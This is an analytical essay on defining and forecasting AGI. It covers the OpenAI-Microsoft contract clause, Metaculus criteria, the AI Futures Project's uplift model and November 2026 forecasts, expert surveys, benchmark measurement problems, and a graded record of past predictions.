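Profit appeals to lawyers as a test for AGI because companies already calculate it under established rules, outside auditors check it, and a court can read the accounts without deciding what intelligence is. It is less appealing if the contract counts profit a system *could* generate, because auditors can check past earnings much more easily than a forecast.

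Profit is a very poor measure of generality. Apple has made more than $100 billion in a year, mostly by selling phones, and an AI that could only design successful drugs might earn as much. A general system could also earn very little. If two companies each built an AI that could do any office job, they might cut their prices until neither made much money. Neither system would then pass the profit test, but either would probably pass if its owner had a monopoly. The result depends on competition, costs and how quickly customers adopt the product, as well as on what the AI can do.

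In October 2025, when OpenAI restructured and Microsoft received a stake of about 27%, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board. This addressed who decides, but the experts would still have needed a definition to apply. In February 2026, the companies jointly stated that the definition and the procedure were unchanged.

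Two months later, the two companies removed the AGI trigger. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* calls the old AGI clause controversial. Replacing it with fixed dates removed a possible source of very expensive litigation, because an expert panel no longer has to decide whether AGI has been reached.

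### Who decides, and what they stand to gain

The original contract let OpenAI's board declare AGI, although OpenAI had the most to gain from the decision. A declaration could have freed the company's future technology from Microsoft's claims. Microsoft had the opposite interest, and Huxiu puts Microsoft's income from the partnership between 2023 and 2025 at about $30 billion. The expert panel was a sensible answer to this conflict, but it never had to rule.

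The stricter Metaculus question can resolve in three ways: a demonstration that meets every criterion, a confident and credible statement by the developers that their system could meet them, or a majority vote of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. The developers' statement is the weakest safeguard, because a company may want the publicity. It would still have to claim the listed abilities specifically, so the remarks that OpenAI's president made about AGI in September would not be enough.

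Metaculus's forecasters have little reason to care how a question resolves, beyond wanting to be right. But a question's criteria are hard to fix once people have made predictions. If Metaculus dropped the Atari game requirement now, people who had predicted a late date because of it would lose points even though they had read the question carefully.

Both sides of the bet must accept the judges, which should keep out obvious partisans. Marcus and Brundage have each promised to donate their full share whoever wins, so the result affects only who chooses the charities. They probably care more about their reputations than about that choice. When the criteria include terms such as "Pulitzer-caliber", the choice of judges could affect the result as much as the state of AI does.

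Since April, OpenAI's executives have been able to talk about AGI without affecting Microsoft's licence. Around the time of Astra's release, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, estimated that the company was 80% of the way there. Under the old contract, OpenAI's board would have had to settle whether the company had reached AGI before it could invoke the clause.

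## Dating AGI from a proxy and the objections to it

Forecasters on Metaculus can use any method to arrive at a date for AGI, but others calculate one from a proxy, usually in four steps. They choose a measure, fit a trend to its past values, decide what value would count as AGI or as a step towards it, and add time for whatever the measure misses. The trend comes mainly from data, but the other steps depend on judgment. For example, choosing a different target moved the time-horizon dates by nearly two years at the current growth rate.

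### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project is a research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI automates coding, then AI research, and becomes superintelligent within about a year. The group forecasts three milestones:

- An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
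- A Superhuman AI Researcher is an AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is what the group means by AGI.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, uses three measures to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive: METR's time horizon, the leading AI company's revenue, and coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) prefer coding uplift because it is easier to say what value an Automated Coder would need. They are not sure that any finite time horizon would be enough.

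The simplest version of their uplift method needs three numbers. If u is today's uplift, U is the uplift at which the Automated Coder arrives, and u − 1 doubles every d months, then

months = d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a threshold of 20. Reaching that threshold requires 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. The table shows how the date changes if one of these numbers is different. All the alternative values come from evidence the group discusses.

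| Change | Months from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | 33 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The full model also allows for changes in computing power and for AI speeding up its own development. Each forecaster decides how much weight to give the three measures, then adjusts the result for what the model leaves out. Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%. Eli Lifland moved the date later to allow for unknown mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. Kokotajlo moved it a month earlier, because progress had been about 75% as fast as in *AI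 2027*, which on its own would imply mid-2027. These were their final forecasts for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Three people using the same model got median dates more than two years apart and 90th-percentile dates 40 years apart. All three assumed that companies would move as fast as technically feasible.

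Kokotajlo was struck that all three measures gave him almost the same date. Their agreement is only weakly reassuring, because he had guessed the inputs for all three. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says the forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing inputs.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A much bigger change followed METR's report on Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculated from that report that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even under the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

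All the forecasters now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. They checked the date of the Superhuman AI Researcher with several methods:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
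| Trend in research taste, the ability to choose good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in uplift gained per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in uplift as reported by staff | Mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support for these dates than it would be if they were independent. Nearly all of that evidence concerns one company, and METR's report influenced the forecasters more than anything else. If METR overestimated the effect of AI, that error would make several of these dates too early.

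The group's model had given a 4% chance to something that a measurement then suggested had happened. The group looked for faults in its model, but it would also have been reasonable to suspect the measurement and move the dates by less, because METR's own estimates of the overall acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 and its figure for AI's share was a guess.

### How wording moves the date

Surveys of experts don't require choosing a trend to extrapolate, but the answers depend heavily on how the question defines AGI. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research organisation, asked some AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047. It asked others when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people, and their combined forecast was a 10% chance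 by 2037 and 50% by 2116.

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The median date for occupations should therefore be no later than the one for tasks, but it was 69 years later. Perhaps the word "occupation" made people think of responsibility and trust, or of jobs such as priest or athlete. Quoting only one of the two medians would seriously misrepresent what the researchers believed. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends pooling the answers and reporting a range, which gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

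The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a newer survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, conducted in April and May 2026. The panel had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced it. Its definition of AGI requires a commercially available system that costs at most five times as much as human labour and outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. For the survey question, AGI counts as having arrived when more than half of the panel agrees that it exists.

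The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, said 2047. The experts' 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Including that chance, AGI becomes as likely as not when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8). The experts gave conditional probabilities of 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts that date around 2057.

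Different definitions cannot explain the gap between the panel's forecast and the AI Futures Project's. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is, if anything, a harder standard than the panel's AGI, yet the project gives it a substantial chance before 2028. The panel's experts gave AGI only a 25% chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. They answered before GPT-6 Astra and METR's report on Anthropic, which may explain some of the gap but surely not decades of it.

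Expectations also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff and 39% of American adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Over half of the staff, but only 5% of American workers, expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Anthropic's staff know more about AI and do work that AI is better suited to, but people who expect rapid progress are also more likely to join an AI company. 80,000 Hours compared five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and judged none of them especially reliable.

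### Scores without a natural unit

Percentages have no natural unit, so whether progress looks steady depends on the scale. Scores of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% in successive years rise by equal steps in percentage points. Statisticians often convert percentages to log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures. On that scale the steps are 0.98, 0.81 and 0.98, so progress seems to slow down and then speed up again.

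The choice of scale can move a forecast by years. The best result on the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI on freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 15.8% in July 2026. The table shows when it would reach 95% if it kept rising at the same pace, with "the same pace" defined in three ways. Because the harness also improved, this rise is a poor basis for a real forecast, but it illustrates how much the choice of scale matters.

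| What stays constant | Date of reaching 95% |
|---|---|
| The factor by which the score multiplies | April 2027 |
| The gain in log-odds | April 2028 |
| The gain in percentage points | Around the end of 2030 |

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, blames this problem for part of his own forecasting record. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he says he had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can be as large as one from 10% to 20%. In log-odds, those two rises are 0.71 and 0.81, while a rise from 10% to 12% is 0.20.

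One response is to use measures that have units, such as hours, dollars or uplift. These make the threshold easier to understand, but forecasters still have to decide which quantity they expect to grow steadily. In Anthropic's staff surveys, coding uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. At that pace, going from 2 to 20 would take about 8 months if uplift minus one grows exponentially, as the AI Futures Project assumes, or about 14 months if uplift itself grows exponentially.

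The objection applies only to extrapolation, not to thresholds, because a system passes 95% on the same day whichever scale a forecaster uses. Forecasters can also test which scale would have best predicted past scores. But with only a few years of comparable data, several scales may predict those scores about equally well and still give different dates.

### Whether the proxies share one ability

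Forecasting the date of AGI from benchmark scores requires assuming that untested abilities improve along with the benchmarked ones. This assumption would be more plausible if a single general ability explained all the scores.

Zhu's analysis of twelve benchmarks supports the idea of a single general ability, though part of the pattern may reflect models' release dates. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation they shared. About half of the variation in that factor was associated with release date. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which can make unrelated abilities look like one. After Zhu adjusted for release date, the factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, but it remained dominant.

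The number of abilities also depends on the method. Zhu found that several abilities predicted scores slightly better than one did, but with methods based on decision trees, one ability predicted them better. Zhu also cites earlier studies that found three factors in one set of models and eight in another.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing. They ranked 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. Capability tests with different labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed as closely as tests with the same label did. Safety tests with the same label often produced quite different rankings. Sometimes tests with the same format agreed more closely than tests of the same concept.

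This partly helps forecasters, because a single index loses less information than they might fear. It also means rising scores in reasoning, knowledge and comprehension are not three independent signs of AGI. But Desai and colleagues used only tests with a single question and answer, so their results provide little evidence about long projects.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that two abilities will reach human level together. If three successive models score 10%, 50% and 90% on one test and 1%, 5% and 9% on another, the scores correlate perfectly, yet the third model has nearly solved the first test while still failing most of the second. A general factor shows which models are ahead, but the date of AGI depends on the ability that reaches human level last. GPT-5, for example, lacked long-term memory even though it led on many benchmarks at the time.

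### Parts and wholes

Small error rates can add up over a long job, as the 20-step example showed. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a separate problem with inferring job performance from benchmark results. Each step of the argument can have good evidence behind it without the steps connecting to support the conclusion.

For example, one study might show that a bare model answers legal questions accurately when given the relevant texts. A second might show that lawyers catch most of the errors in memos from a legal-research product that is built on that model but finds its own sources. Both studies could be sound, but calling both "legal reasoning" hides the missing step from a model given the texts to a product that has to find them. Reynolds recommends checking whether the system, population, conditions, outcome and period at the end of one study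 match those at the start of the next.

The missing step can matter a lot. Vendors advertised their legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because of the tools' design, but Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts contain several steps of this kind. METR's acceleration figure covers well-specified tasks that benchmarks can grade. A Superhuman AI Researcher also has to do well at research that nobody can grade quickly, and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to match experts in law, medicine and management. Evidence that progress on benchmark tasks is accelerating does not by itself show that AI will soon master this other work.

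A forecaster could answer that an automated researcher would fill the gaps by inventing better training methods. That may be right, but the benchmark trend is no evidence of what the research would discover. The better remedy is to test the AI on the whole job. A company can give it the job for a month instead of relying on the chain of studies. This works for measuring present ability but not for forecasting, because future models can't be tested yet.

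### Tasks that training can reward

Developers can train AI most effectively at work whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics, and benchmarks mostly consist of tasks of this kind. Dates based on benchmarks may therefore be too early for other work.

The best evidence for this comes from software. A Redwood Research author estimates that AI's time horizon is about 20 times longer on software tasks whose results are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of only about 4. On randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks.

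Forecasters can convert such a gap into a delay if both horizons keep growing at the same rate. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of two or three amounts to a modest delay of four to six months. But Ramez Naam's critique of METR's chart compared it with OpenAI's own usage data, and once adjusted to the same success rate, that comparison gave a factor of about 27, or a delay of about 17 months. The delay could be longer if the gap is widening, and Redwood Research's underestimate of the first gap shows that this is easy to misjudge. The gap between METR's tasks and work inside AI companies did not seem to be growing rapidly.

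This arithmetic works only for tasks that have a time horizon. There is no success rate to extrapolate where models have so far produced nothing useful, as when they designed tests for METR. Models may still master such work, but a trend in checkable work is very weak evidence of when they will.

### AGI as a gradual change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of AI ability will suddenly transform the economy. They say firms first have to find uses for the technology, reorganise work around it and deal with regulation. If they are right, a forecast of when AGI will arrive is of little use for predicting when people's lives will change.

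Business surveys from early 2026 fit this view. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. It found that 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. Most of the executives used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

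These figures mostly describe the effects of models that are now obsolete, and three-year averages hide recent changes. Still, the objection is right that no single day will separate a world without AGI from a world with it. Sacher and colleagues found that, among both Anthropic's staff and American workers, people who expect AI to do more of their own work also expect higher unemployment, but that inference leaves out adoption.

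Forecasters can answer part of the objection by dating several milestones separately, as the AI Futures Project does. AI research is also an exception to slow adoption, because AI companies can use a new model on the day they finish training it, without waiting for customers or regulators. OpenAI's researchers, for example, greatly increased their use of agents in a single summer. If automating research speeds up AI progress, the date it happens matters even if most firms take a decade to change. However, a forecast that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work in 2027 does not imply that white-collar workers will lose their jobs that year.

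### An audit of the evidence

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public record could not support the analysis without strong extra assumptions. He then audited the record up to 12 August 2026, using 62 selected systems and 12 benchmark versions.

Many forecasts assume that capability rises with training compute, so they need systems for which both are known. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Companies had stopped disclosing enough to estimate compute for their leading models, and none of the closed models from 2026 in the sample had an estimate. All 35 open-weight models had a compute estimate, but METR had not measured a time horizon for any of them. Treating the figures as missing at random would be a mistake, because they are missing for the systems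 that forecasts are about.

The evidence also comes from few sources. METR's time-horizon programme produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%), and because these share tasks, scoring and curve fitting, they can all be wrong in the same direction. Costa calculates that the sources contribute so unevenly that the record is equivalent to one with fewer than two equally represented sources.

Changing to a new version of a test can also distort the trend. For seven systems that METR measured on both its old and new task collections, a doubling of the old horizon corresponded to about a 2.3-fold rise in the new one, so joining the two series without a correction would make progress appear to accelerate. Scores on the harder successor to the exam MMLU look like a simple shift of the MMLU scores in log-odds, but not in percentages. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion between versions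 would take about 23 to 31 systems tested on both, but he had six or seven.

The audit covers only part of AI measurement. Costa chose systems for an analysis of compute and capability, which probably increased METR's share, and the audit excludes results in private company records. He concludes that a forecast date depends on which versions, methods and sources went into it, not that forecasting is impossible. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts are open to the same criticism, since METR supplied both the report that changed them and much of the older trend data.

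### Predictions that came early and late

Past forecasts have been wrong in both directions. The table combines examples from Todd and from the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades prominent predictions.

| Prediction | Predicted for | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem (median of AI researchers, December 2024) | About 2054 | September 2026 |
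| 97% on FrontierMath (Todd, August 2025) | 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, August 2025) | End of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them (superforecasters) | End of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI makes radiologists obsolete | 2021 | Missed |
| AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
| AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
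| AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. The researchers' median was 28 years too late, and the experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Forecasts of the time horizon were little more accurate. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert expected the best 80% horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of the year, but METR reported one of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

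The predictions that expected events too soon were mostly about whole jobs or AI in general. By September, the AI Forecast Ledger had settled only five predictions, and only the one about a gold medal at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The ledger deliberately collects the loudest claims, so its 20% success rate doesn't represent forecasters as a whole. Todd looked at the last 18 months and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

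*AI 2027* made errors of both kinds. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. An objection published in Second Thoughts is that this average relies heavily on benchmark scores and data-centre construction, while uplift had reached only 17% of the predicted level. Revenue, however, is now above the prediction. The scenario predicted that the leading company would earn $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. If METR's November estimate is right, the speed-up from AI is also five months ahead of the scenario.

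Kokotajlo's older scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, has a similarly mixed record. He predicted in 2021 that text predictors would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves while reasoning, and then act as agents. Nardo (2026) judges in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that such technical forecasts were mostly right and that the political and cultural ones were mostly wrong. Nardo expects politics and the economy to influence AI more from now on, which would make a good record of predicting capabilities less useful.

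The record of past predictions gives people who underestimated benchmark progress reason to expect earlier dates for tasks a computer can check. It doesn't justify earlier dates for whole jobs, where progress has been slower than prominent predictions.

Anthropic has said that it expects "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* credits the company for making a prediction at all, but says a more precise one, with intermediate steps that outsiders could check, would have been better. The post tries to make the prediction testable and considers it unlikely to come true.
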